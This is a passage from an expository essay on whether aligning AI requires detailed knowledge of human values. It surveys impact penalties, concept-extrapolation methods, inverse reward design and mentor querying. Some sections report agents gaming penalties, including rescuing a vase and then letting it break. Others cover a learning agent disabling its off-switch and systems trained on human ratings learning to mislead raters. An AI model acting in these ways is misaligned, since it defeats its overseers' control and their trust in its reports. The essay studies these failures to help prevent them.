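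People rank these effects the other way round, and Armstrong thinks only their values explain why. They care a great deal about who controls the AI's machinery once the strawberries are finished, and hardly at all about which children are born because different couples happened to meet.

One commenter doubted that people are indifferent to things like chaotic changes in the weather, arguing that they leave the weather to luck because they can't control it. If an AI could work out that running a fan for a few minutes would eventually steer a hurricane into a city, people would care very much about the fan. Armstrong replied that people would still be mostly indifferent to some changes, such as the same weather arriving six days late. The commenter's point seems to support Armstrong's argument, because an AI that foresees more consequences has more of them to rank.

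### A bucket of water

Reversibility seems a more neutral standard, since whether a change can be undone looks like a matter of physics. Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, tested this with a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. In its way is a bucket of water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool. The quickest route is to run straight through and knock the bucket into the pool.

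The robot does the same thing to the same water in each of three cases. If people only want a bucketful of water, the robot can undo its action by dipping the bucket in the pool. If somebody had balanced the water's salts for an industrial process, undoing it takes a lot of careful work. If a widow was keeping the water from her husband's last bath, nothing can undo it.

A robot that avoided every irreversible change would never move, because almost every action permanently destroys something, even if only the exact arrangement of some molecules. Armstrong concludes that the robot must sometimes kick the bucket and sometimes walk round it, and that only human preferences distinguish these cases.

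Commenters suggested ways to do without knowledge of human values. A robot that counted the cost of restoring things would be more careful with a rare mixture of salts, because it costs more to replace. A robot that considered later effects could also leave the bucket alone if the wrong salts would make a nuclear reactor explode. These suggestions work for the industrial bucket but not for the widow's, because her bathwater is cheap to imitate and no machine depends on it.

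### Counting what remains in reach

Researchers had already tried to define impact without listing everything people care about. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring impact by how many states of the world an agent puts out of reach.

Let R(x; s) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the agent can get there at once, 0 if it never can, and somewhere in between if the journey is long or uncertain. Let b be a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. With N possible states, the penalty for being in x is

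d(x; b) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0),

where the sum runs over every state s. This is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. If an agent pushes a box into a corner and permanently loses access to 6 of 20 states, the penalty is 0.3 (ignoring travel time). If it pushes the box aside and loses only one state, the penalty is 0.05.

The agent then maximises its task reward minus β times the penalty, where β is a number the designer chooses. With a suitable β, a robot will break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward is large and there is no other way to earn it, but it won't break a vase to save a few steps.

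Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in gridworlds, small simulated environments made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. An agent penalised for departures from the starting state took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. In another, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. When the agent was penalised for departures from what would have happened if it had never acted, it rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

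The solution was to compare each action with doing nothing at that step only, and to forecast the delayed effects of each choice. With this baseline, relative reachability gave near-optimal behaviour in both gridworlds and in a third with a box and a corner. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 with the sushi, 0.98 with the vase and 0 with the box. So the sushi and vase tests mostly detected problems caused by a badly designed penalty, and only the box test showed the penalty preventing damage the agent would otherwise have done.

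### Keeping random goals achievable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a broader measure, attainable utility preservation, in *Conservative Agency* (2019). The designer gives the agent auxiliary goals in addition to its task. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it receives a penalty for any action that changes how well it could achieve them.

Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

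penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the reward for its task and λ sets how cautious it is. Suppose that after doing nothing the agent could expect 10 for one auxiliary goal and 6 for another, and that some action would change these to 7 and 8. The penalty is 3 + 2 = 5. Dividing by 16 gives about 0.31, and with λ = 0.67 the action costs the agent about 0.21.

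Gains count as well as losses because an agent that disables its off-switch can pursue almost any goal better. Turner and colleagues wanted it to pay for that. They tested the method in five gridworlds:

| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | fails | passes | passes |
| Bumping into a person | fails | passes | passes |
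| Disabling its off-switch | fails | fails | passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to break | passes | fails | passes |
| Stopping a pallet that was already moving | passes | passes | passes |

The relative reachability agent in this comparison used the older baseline. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their design choices instead. The version of their agent that passed all five planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. Another version, which learned by trial and error, disabled the off-switch unless λ was above 1, and with λ above 1 it never reached the goal square in the gridworlds that had one.

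Surprisingly, five random auxiliary goals were enough to make the agent behave cautiously, although nobody had told it what counted as a side effect. Turner and colleagues explain this by saying that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. For example, broken factory equipment hinders anyone who wanted to make something with it.

### How values get in

A random goal assigns random rewards to states, but the designer still decides which states to distinguish, so random goals don't refute Armstrong. If the robot by the pool distinguishes only "full bucket" and "empty bucket", it can still reach both after kicking the bucket over, so its relative reachability penalty is 0. If it distinguishes "full of the original mixture", "full of pool water" and "empty", it can no longer reach the first of these three states, and the penalty is 0.33. Similarly, a random goal can reward keeping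 the original mixture only if the robot's description of the world includes that mixture.

Almost everything in the gridworlds was also worth protecting. The person in them was an object that disappeared when the agent touched it. The agent would have given the same protection to a pot plant on wheels that moved in the same way. This is harmless in a test but would be harmful in a burning building.

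Information about values also enters through the choice of penalty weight. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights (β) and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure that stood for the designer's true preferences. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious weight (λ) and reducing it until the agent does something useful. This takes less information, but somebody still has to judge whether the behaviour is useful.

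Even a baseline of "doing nothing" can bring in values. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a robot driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Compared with that crash, the robot gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but a designer who specifies that has described how people want cars to behave.

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that people care much more about keeping some states reachable than others, and suggested learning weights for the states from human feedback. In the discussion of the bucket, Krakovna said that impact measures can use information about preferences, as long as they need less of it than learning human values in general would. Armstrong fully agreed. He thought such a measure needs only part of people's values, because people with very different values can still agree on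 what counts as low impact.

Turner thought the bucket was the wrong test. He wanted to stop an AI from taking so much power that people could no longer get it to do what they wanted, a theme he developed in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He wasn't trying to make it work out which changes matter to people. This is a good reply for catastrophes. Almost anything people might want becomes harder to get if a machine seizes control, so a measure could plausibly detect a takeover without information about what people want. But such a measure doesn't protect the widow, and most of the harm an assistant could do in everyday work is closer to her case than to a takeover.

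### Impact measures in 2026

The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical in anything larger than a gridworld. Newer work mostly concerns agents built on language models, and the agents' designers usually supply the value information openly. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of Turner and colleagues' penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with evaluators that the designer picks, such as smaller language models. They also adjust λ during use, raising it after each bad outcome, so the designer has to define "bad outcome".

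*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied risky actions by language-model agents in evaluations, for instance with simulated tools. Some systems also block hard-to-reverse actions at runtime. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses baselines differently, to judge how badly an agent has done.

The trade-off between caution and usefulness also appears in language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do one another favours, some of which can harm a team that isn't there to object. After the researchers penalised such harm, its rate among the risky favours fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. The researchers supplied the definition of harm used in the penalty, so it didn't have to be learned.

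Language models also have their own rankings of harms. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether they will give up resources to avoid killing animals. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. A measure that only counted lost animals would treat the two kinds the same, so the models were using some further information. That information may not match the ranking their users would choose.

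### What a good assistant needs to know

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed with Armstrong that "large" and "dangerous" depend on human values, but thought little followed from this, because any very capable AI will have some information about human values. He remarked in 2021 that the language model GPT-3 already had a great deal, possibly more than he did, and that its developers would have had to try hard to prevent this. He objected to the inference that an AI that needs some information about human values needs all of it.

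Shah's alternative is an AI that behaves like a well-motivated personal assistant. Armstrong had imagined an AI whose actions would determine which of two successor designs people deploy, when either would take the world into unknown territory. Shah's assistant would explain the two options, help people understand the consequences, and let them choose. It would need to know what they would want to hear about, but it wouldn't need a theory of the good life for every exotic case.

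Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, took a similar position. He agreed that nobody should build a powerful AI with no connection to human values. But he thought an AI could learn to avoid anything people would plainly or even arguably object to, and still do useful tasks such as making him a cup of tea. If every option seemed wrong, it would do nothing and leave the decision to its supervisor.

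Byrnes asks us to imagine working for Alice. If she says, "Help me as much as you can, but do nothing when you're in doubt," the job is manageable. We can watch her, ask her questions, and stick to actions we have good evidence she accepts. The job becomes extremely hard if she instead asks us to write a formula for everything she wants and maximize it in every possible situation, and one mistake in the formula could be disastrous.

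Armstrong answered that even the tea-making AI would need information about which side effects are acceptable in exchange for a cup of tea. He thought this would include so much about human preferences that fully aligning the AI would take very little more.

Byrnes suspected that Armstrong was picturing a long list of things Alice cares about, in which each item takes the same effort to add, so that a list long enough to keep her safe would be almost as long as the complete one. Byrnes thinks instead that an AI that watches enough videos of people can learn the concept of behaviour that nearly everyone finds acceptable, and the designers then have to attach its motivation to that one concept. More complicated norms would take more videos to learn, but attaching the AI's motivation to them would take no more work. Capturing all of Alice's peculiarities would still take much more effort.

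This seems right about ordinary life. A considerate house guest knows not to read the host's letters or give away the cat, even without knowing which mug the host likes best. It is less clear what the guest should do when no guest has ever been in a similar position, and Armstrong's argument is about such cases. Byrnes would have the AI treat "this takes the world into unknown territory" as a reason to stop and consult. But the AI would also have to extend the concept of "unknown territory" to new cases, and every action leads to a world that is slightly new.

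Byrnes suggested requiring every plan to look less than 1% like "causing destruction", less than 1% like "something the supervisor would dislike", and so on. One commenter objected that an AI searching for plans that meet these requirements would find some that break rules nobody had thought to write down.

Armstrong's longer reply, *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, develops a related worry. An AI might persuade somebody to do something reasonable by showing him a normal-looking video whose colours happen to hypnotise him. An observer would see typical behaviour with a typical result. Byrnes answered that he meant an AI that checks its whole plan, as it understands it, against the concept of being helpful and following norms, not one that tries to look acceptable to observers. Such an AI would know about the hypnosis. This meets the objection if the AI's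 concept counts hypnosis by colour scheme as manipulation, which depends on how the AI extends the concept to something people have never done.

By the end of the exchange, the disagreement had narrowed. Armstrong wrote that everyone involved agreed an AI could be aligned without knowing all of human values, as long as it knew enough to work out the rest when it needed to. He thinks the AI would have to start with more knowledge of values than it seems. For instance, an assistant that asks for guidance has to know when a question matters. Asking "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" wastes time unless, for example, a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall.

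In the comments, Shah's side argued that a woman called Alice could help Bob in this way without knowing what he would value after long reflection. She might even help an alien, though with some mistakes. Armstrong doubted that she could help a sufficiently strange alien, because she would misread its answers by assuming that it thought as people do. The other commenter replied that Alice should first learn how the alien thinks, and be very cautious in the meantime. Bob is an easier case than the alien because Alice already shares most of his assumptions. An AI that starts without those assumptions would have to acquire them, so the alien is the better test of how much information the assistant needs.

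### When people don't know what they want

Wei Dai, a frequent writer on alignment, questioned whether an AI assistant can safely leave the remaining decisions to people. Suppose a friend sends you a new moral argument about a decision you are about to make, and your AI suspects that a hostile AI wrote it to manipulate you. If your AI shows you the argument, you may be taken in. If it blocks everything suspicious, you can no longer discuss moral questions with other people. To do better, it would have to tell sound moral reasoning from reasoning designed to persuade, and Dai doesn't see how anyone would train it to do that. Or suppose you ask it to make you permanently more faithful to your religion. It can do that, but you may be wrong about what you ought to value.

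Shah answered that his claim covered a narrower kind of failure, in which the AI doesn't know which outcomes a person would dislike. Such an AI might inject somebody with heroin because the person will then want more of it. In Dai's cases, the AI may fail even though it understands its user perfectly well. Shah hoped that an AI could at least warn its user that an argument was one-sided, but Dai feared that the AI's own counterarguments could be just as manipulative.

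Dai and Shah came closest to agreement about threats. Somebody might threaten to create a huge number of suffering simulated people unless you hand over your money. Dai pointed out that such threats work partly because people are unsure how much this suffering should count against other goods. Shah granted that an assistant's full knowledge of human values would help here in a way that its good intentions alone wouldn't. He still thought badly motivated AI was about a hundred times as likely as manipulation by AI to cause an existential catastrophe, while Dai put the ratio between one and five. Shah called his own figures very fake, so they mainly indicate how far apart the two were.

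Dai's cases show that an AI that defers to people gets only the values those people have worked out, which may not be enough when someone is trying to change their minds. The cases don't show that an AI needs more information about values to avoid ordinary harm.

### Honesty and schmonesty

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI's motives can be safe without being especially human-like. He was responding to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AIs strange drives, with catastrophic results. Carlsmith agrees that the drives may well be strange. He also accepts that an AI that pushed slightly wrong values to their limit over the long term would leave a world with almost nothing that people value.

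But he thinks that developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power. It needs motives that filter its actions, much as an honest person rejects a lie without trying to maximise honesty in the world. Filtering tolerates more error than maximising does. A classifier with a slightly odd concept of "cat" can still recognise most new pictures of cats, but the oddities have much more influence on the result if someone searches for the image that best fits that concept.

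Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is safe if the two concepts also match in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Two honest people may also disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases, and we don't conclude from this that one of them will lie to us.

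This argument lowers the accuracy a safe extension needs, but it doesn't remove the need for information about human values. Schmonesty resembles honesty because the AI learned it from examples of behaviour that people had judged honest. The argument also depends on where the two concepts differ. Carlsmith is reassured by how well image classifiers handle unfamiliar pictures. But the fifty image networks D'Amour and colleagues studied scored alike only on ordinary pictures, so good behaviour in familiar cases is limited evidence of good behaviour in unfamiliar ones.

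Carlsmith recognises that an AI may try to get around the filter. Developers will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and an AI that wants the money but won't lie may look for a way to mislead people without lying. The filter also needs the right weight. If it is too weak, the AI will lie when enough is at stake, and if it is too strong, the AI will be too timid to be useful. Choosing this weight is the same problem as choosing λ, and somebody has to decide how much usefulness to give up.

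He would therefore also restrict what an AI is able to do, so that its motives don't have to block every route to power. He admits that strange motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, and he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on them in AIs smarter than people. He places his hopes mainly in less powerful systems, which could help researchers make the next generation safer before anyone has to depend on such motives for long.

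## Can human feedback and queries supply the missing information?

An assistant that consults people needs a way to choose its questions. The usual method is to keep several rules that fit the labels, find a case on which they disagree, and ask a person about that case.

In the vault example, four rules fit the two labels: S (the screen shows the diamond), R (the diamond is in the room), "S and R", and "S or R". If the owner says the diamond is gone when a photograph covers the lens, and says it is there when a coat covers the camera, only R is left. If the designer had allowed only two rules, S and R, either answer alone would have been enough to single out R.

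A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possible rules, so finding one rule among N can take log₂ N answers or more. With 24 unlabelled cases and no assumptions about the rule, 2²⁴ rules are possible, so the system has to ask about all 24 cases. It can ask about fewer only if it starts with a short list of possible rules.

The owner's two answers were facts about where the diamond was, which a scale under the pedestal could also have supplied. The system could learn from them which question she meant, but not what she wants from a diamond. If the system asks about the plan that grinds the diamond to dust, her answer may depend on whether she hopes to sell it or keep it because it was her grandmother's. The same procedure would then collect information about her values.

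### Confident and wrong

Many systems keep only one rule and request human feedback on the cases where that rule is least certain. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, show how this can miss the cases that matter. Their main example is a classifier that tells land birds from water birds. Most photographs show each kind of bird in its own habitat, so the classifier may learn to recognise the background. It will then label a duck standing in a field as a land bird with high confidence, so the system won't request feedback on that photograph.

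They reproduced the problem with a simple classifier and two numerical features. Only the first feature determined the right label, but in most training cases the two rose and fell together. The classifier used both and was confidently wrong about a large range of cases. It requested labels for uncertain cases that it already classified correctly, so it learned little from the answers.

Their remedy uses records of where each picture came from, such as the country or the camera. The system averages its uncertainty over all the pictures from each source and requests labels for pictures from the sources with the highest averages. A region full of ducks in fields may stand out even if the system is overconfident about many of the ducks. This made classifiers more accurate on the groups they handled worst, but someone must have recorded a detail that happens to correlate with the difference between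 groups.

### Happy faces

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, built a benchmark called HappyFaces to test whether a system can find the competing rules for itself. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled images, the expression and the caption always agree, so the labels could refer to either. A second, unlabelled set includes some images in which they conflict, such as a smiling face captioned "SAD".

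The system has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for captions, without being told about either feature. Its score is the average accuracy of the two across all four combinations of face and caption. A system that learned only the captions and returned that classifier twice would be right about every caption and half the expressions, for a score of 75%, so only scores above that show success. Once the system has both classifiers, a person can show which one she meant by classifying a single image whose expression and caption conflict. Her answer also determines how to classify every other such image.

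Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, had already proposed a method of this kind, called DivDis. It trains one network with several output parts (heads), each of which must classify the labelled data correctly. It also pushes the heads' answers on unlabelled data towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer reveals nothing about another's. Making the heads disagree might not be enough, since a classifier that always gives the opposite answer to another still relies on the same feature. A person then labels the cases on which the heads differ most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

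Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of the bird task in which every labelled bird had the matching background. They measured accuracy on the group each classifier handled worst, such as water birds on land. With two heads and 16 answers, DivDis reached 82.4%. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8%, and adding the questions raised this only to 36.0%. So the answers helped little unless the system had already found a good rule for the person to choose. In a task that joined pictures of vehicles to pictures of digits, one answer was enough to identify the better head.

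In one of their examples, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin tube that doctors insert to treat it, so a classifier may learn to detect the tube and miss patients who have not been treated yet. A radiologist who labels one untreated patient's X-ray answers with a medical fact, and she does not need to explain why anyone would want to treat a collapsed lung.

### Where the rules come from

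A system can find competing rules this way only if its unlabelled data include cases where they differ. If every unlabelled clip of the vault shows an ordinary day, S and R agree on every clip, so training for disagreement cannot separate them.

Which method suits the data also depends on the proportions of the four combinations of screen and room. If they are equally common, S and R agree half the time and are independent, which suits DivDis. If the clips contain only photographs over the lens and coats over the camera, S and R never agree, which suits D-BAT, a method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that trains each new rule to contradict the earlier ones as much as possible on unlabelled data.

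*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that each diversification method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data moved away from the proportions that suited that method. Using the second-best network design and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. The researchers could also choose unlabelled data that let one design succeed while another did no better than guessing, and other data that reversed this result. Finding more than two rules did not meaningfully improve performance. They assumed throughout that an oracle picked the best rule available, so even perfect human feedback on which rule to pick would not have prevented these failures.

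Armstrong's group tried to reduce this sensitivity with ACE, an "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation" (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*). The designer sets a minimum share of unlabelled cases on which two classifiers should disagree. If there are 1,000 images and the minimum is 10%, ACE finds the 100 on which the classifiers are already most inclined to disagree. It then trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently about those 100, but leaves them free to agree about the other 900.

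Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image and language datasets in which the two concepts matched perfectly in the labelled data. With the minimum at 10%, ACE did best when the concepts conflicted in 10% of the unlabelled cases. With the minimum at 50%, it did best when they conflicted in half or more, but did poorly when they conflicted less often. ACE therefore still depends on the designer guessing the share of conflicting cases well, although Daniels and colleagues also propose ways to estimate it without labels. They used the correct test answers to match the classifiers to the two concepts, so the comparison measures how well each method found the concepts, not how easily a person could choose between them. ACE was also competitive at detecting tampered measurements, a task close to the vault problem.

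Even the number of sensible rules depends on which cases turn up. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI alignment podcast AXRP, Armstrong describes images of two stacked zeros, labelled "zero", and two stacked 1s, labelled "one". People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit. A computer could also use the left curve of the upper zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments. Distinguishing the upper digit from the lower is useful if the new images put a zero above a 1, but a different distinction is useful if they combine half of one digit with half of another. Armstrong says that deciding only two features matter takes human judgement.

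Value information can enter here before anybody asks a question. The unlabelled clips may show scratches on the pedestal, dust on the lens and thousands of other variations. Nobody has time to say whether each one affects the answer, so a system with two heads needs some reason to separate the photograph from the diamond. It might use how common or simple a difference is, but the owner can care about a change that is rare and hard to describe.

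### A single choice between two pictures

ACE also works on goals. The researchers applied it to the video game in which an agent had learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. The agent explored 50 new levels without any reward information, and ACE produced two possible rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person then looked at two pictures, each showing a situation that scored highly under one of the rewards, and picked the coin.

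After that one choice, the agent trained on the new levels using the chosen reward and got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent, according to *CoinRun*. A third agent, which got no answer and pursued the average of the two rewards, got the coin in 65.42%. Hedging therefore provided about half of the improvement, which was possible because an agent can collect the coin and then run right. Hedging would not help with a smiling face captioned "SAD", because a classifier has to give one answer or the other.

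The person's choice gave information about human values because it showed which outcome the designer wanted. But the two goals they chose between were both easy to recognise in a picture. If the designer had wanted the agent to collect the coin without frightening the monsters, neither picture would have shown whether the monsters were frightened.

### Treating instructions as evidence

People usually give a system a lot of information before it asks anything. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about what she wants rather than a complete statement of it. For example, a designer building a robot to cross dirt and grass might write a reward that favours dirt. She doesn't mention lava because her practice maps have none.

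The method assumes that she tends to write rewards that work well on those maps. Let w be the reward she really wants, v the one she writes, and M the practice maps. The probability that she writes v is

P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β × U(v, w, M)),

where U measures how well a robot following v on those maps would do by the standard of w, and β says how reliably she chooses good rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from v to the probable values of w.

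The maps contain no lava, so the value of lava makes no difference to U, and the robot's beliefs about that value don't change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards. If a square of lava could be worth anything from −10 to +1, a short cut across three squares that saves 5 points of travel could lose 25 points overall, so the robot goes around the lava. In their simulations, robots that planned this way avoided lava far more often than robots that took the written reward literally.

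The written reward contains information about the value of dirt and grass but not of lava. The robot avoids lava only because lava is unfamiliar, and it would also avoid an unfamiliar but harmless patch of moss. To treat them differently, it would have to ask people, or already know something about what lava does and whether people mind.

### How many questions are enough?

The designer of a system that acts for years needs to know how often it will interrupt somebody with a query. If each action independently has a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster, a system that takes 1,000 actions has only a 37% chance of avoiding disaster altogether (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

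In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a system that tries to maximise its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. At each step it can act alone or ask a mentor, who shows it what she would do. They prove that, in general, unless the system keeps asking at a steady rate, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

They also prove that the system can do much better under certain assumptions. The mentor's way of acting must belong to a family simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting where mistakes aren't catastrophic, and an action she takes in one case must be nearly as safe in any very similar case. The system can then become almost as safe as the mentor while asking about a shrinking share of cases. For example, a system that asked 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million would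 have reduced its rate of asking from 1% to 0.1%, although it never stopped asking.

The assumption about similar cases replaces much of the information a designer might otherwise get from the mentor. By most physical measurements, a dog and its mirror image are very similar, but a meal that is safe for one could starve the other. Measuring similarity more finely makes the assumption safer but requires asking the mentor more questions. The guarantee also depends on the mentor's judgment, so if she would approve the photograph over the lens, the system may learn to approve it too.

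Whenever the mentor chooses between outcomes, her actions provide information about human values. If she leaves the widow's bucket where it is and kicks over an ordinary one, the system learns a little about what people treasure. It may not learn why they treasure it, and it can't infer from her actions alone which other buckets to leave in place.

Experiments with the coin game show that it can be hard for an agent to ask for help in time. Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let agents that had learned to run right ask a mentor for help. They compared several ways of deciding when to ask, and found that help consistently improved the agents' performance. But when the decision depended on the agent's internal state, the agent tended to ask only after it had already gone wrong. Further tests suggested that the agent didn't represent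 the coin internally at all, in which case it could hardly ask what to do about it.

### Answers about what a person can see

A person can help the system only with cases she understands, but the vault's owner needs help with plans she doesn't understand. Asking her about a simpler plan works only if that plan distinguishes between the same rules. A staged robbery with a photograph over the camera lens would distinguish S from R, but there may be no equally simple substitute for theft by a method nobody has imagined.

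The person giving feedback may also see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyses systems that learn from such a person's ratings, which reflect what she believes happened. If 99% of the clips that show a diamond come from vaults that still contain one, she will reasonably give each of them a high rating. A system trained to maximise her ratings is then rewarded for producing clips that show a diamond, whether or not the diamond is there. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this sort of training leads a system to make its performance look better than it is, to spend effort on making a good impression, or both.

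They also consider a system that knows what she can and can't see and interprets her ratings accordingly. Sometimes the system can then learn everything it needs to know about which outcomes she prefers. In other cases, ambiguity remains however many ratings she gives. If two outcomes always look the same to her and lead her to the same beliefs, her ratings can't show which one she would prefer.

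A system could give her more information by saying "this plan removes the diamond and leaves a photograph" and asking whether she would accept that. She could answer without detecting the theft herself, and her answer would reveal something about her values. But she would have to rely on the system to describe the plan truthfully, and getting truthful descriptions is the problem the reporter was supposed to solve.

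### Who writes the question?

Even a truthful question can influence the answer. If the system asks, "Will all the diamond's carbon still be in the vault?", the owner may agree that it will and approve the plan. If it asks, "Will you mind finding a heap of powder on the pedestal?", she will probably reject it. Both questions describe the same outcome accurately. Balagopalan and colleagues likewise found that people judged the same dog differently when describing it than when deciding whether it broke a code.

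To learn a person's considered view, a system can offer "neither" as an answer, vary the wording of its questions, and let the person ask questions too. These precautions help most when the person already suspects what is missing, but the mirrored dog's owner had no reason to ask whether it could still eat. Feedback supplies information about human values, but a system needs some of that information already to decide what to ask.

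People also give conflicting answers. Two sisters who inherit the diamond may disagree about the dust because one wants to use it in a drill and the other remembers her grandmother wearing the stone. More data about each sister would explain why they disagree but would not resolve the disagreement.

Asking more people can establish what the majority thinks. If 60% of people would call something harmful, a majority of three people chosen at random will call it harmful only about 65% of the time, while a majority of 101 will do so about 98% of the time. But a larger survey doesn't show whether the system should follow the majority, look for an option that both groups accept, or let each person decide. A clearer question may remove the disagreement if people understood the original differently, but if they understood it and want different things, somebody still has to decide how much each person's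 wishes count.

### What behaviour leaves out

An answer is also behaviour, and behaviour alone doesn't reveal values. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved a general version of this in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward, which describes what a person wants, and a planner, which describes how she turns those wants into actions.

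Suppose the owner always rejects plans that grind up her diamond. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

| What she wants | How she acts | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To keep the stone whole | She chooses what best achieves it | Rejects the plan |
| To have the stone ground up | She chooses what worst achieves it | Rejects the plan |
| Nothing in particular | She rejects such plans by reflex | Rejects the plan |

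More observations don't help, because each explanation can be adjusted to fit whatever she does next. In Skalse and colleagues' guard example, the system could not determine which rewards the guard had, but it started from the assumption that he chose sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption.

They also show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. The absurd explanations require only a complete description of what she does, plus a few lines of code specifying that she acts this way whatever she wants, or that she maximises a reward for acting exactly this way. A realistic explanation has to produce the same behaviour and also separate her wants from her mistakes, so there is little reason to expect it to be simpler. They conclude that a system needs assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to their values, and that it can't get those assumptions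 from the behaviour.

Ordinary conversation relies on such assumptions. If the owner says "please don't grind up my diamond", a listener assumes she is trying to tell him what she wants. Designers can build in this modest assumption. It is harder to build in assumptions about when people are mistaken, tired, joking, or saying what they think others want to hear.

Factual labels need a similar assumption, since a labeller might be lying about where the diamond is. But a system can check her answer against the scale, the other cameras and the next auction. It has no comparable instrument for checking what she wants, so it has to compare her answers with her other behaviour, which it must interpret in the same way. The theorem therefore shows that feedback about values can work only if the system also has some value information from elsewhere.

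### From one value to another

Nobody could answer a separate question about everything they care about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that he wouldn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had occasion to show it. He is also confident that the French president's cousin, whom he has never met, wouldn't want one either. He infers this from things that nearly everyone wants, such as health.

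He argues that a system could do the same, because people value many things for their effects on other things. For example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu. If having flu is worth −100 to her, avoiding it is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine reduces her risk from 10% to 4%, then the vaccine reduces her expected loss from 10 to 4 and is worth 6 to her. A system could also predict that she would refuse a vaccine that didn't work if it had recorded why she wanted this one, but not if it had recorded only that she likes being vaccinated.

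This directly addresses the shortage of labels for strange cases, and it explicitly uses information about values. If the owner keeps the diamond only to sell it, a system with data on what jewellers pay for diamond dust can infer that she would object to the grinding, without having asked her about dust or any other way of ruining the stone's price.

The method works less well for things people value for themselves. If the owner keeps the stone because it was her grandmother's, there may be no further goal from which to infer whether she would accept it with half its atoms replaced. De Font-Reaulx also notes that people's values can rest on false beliefs. Somebody may want to smoke only because he thinks it is harmless, and a system that has inferred this still has to decide whether to buy him cigarettes. The method also starts from values that the system has already inferred from behaviour,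 so it depends on the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say such inference requires.

### Asking about the wrong thing

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that most AI systems collect the wrong kind of data. In her workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), she objects to the assumption that a system can reliably achieve something valuable by pursuing a stand-in described without mentioning values. King Midas made this mistake when he asked for gold instead of the things that make a life go well.

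One of her examples is a recruitment program at Amazon. The company wanted the best candidates, but the program favored applicants who resembled employees it had hired successfully. Most of those employees were men, and the program marked down applications that mentioned things like a women's chess club. Another program was supposed to find the patients who most needed extra care, and used their expected medical costs as the measure. It missed more than half of the Black patients it should have found, because they tended to receive less care, and so had lower costs, unless they were much sicker.

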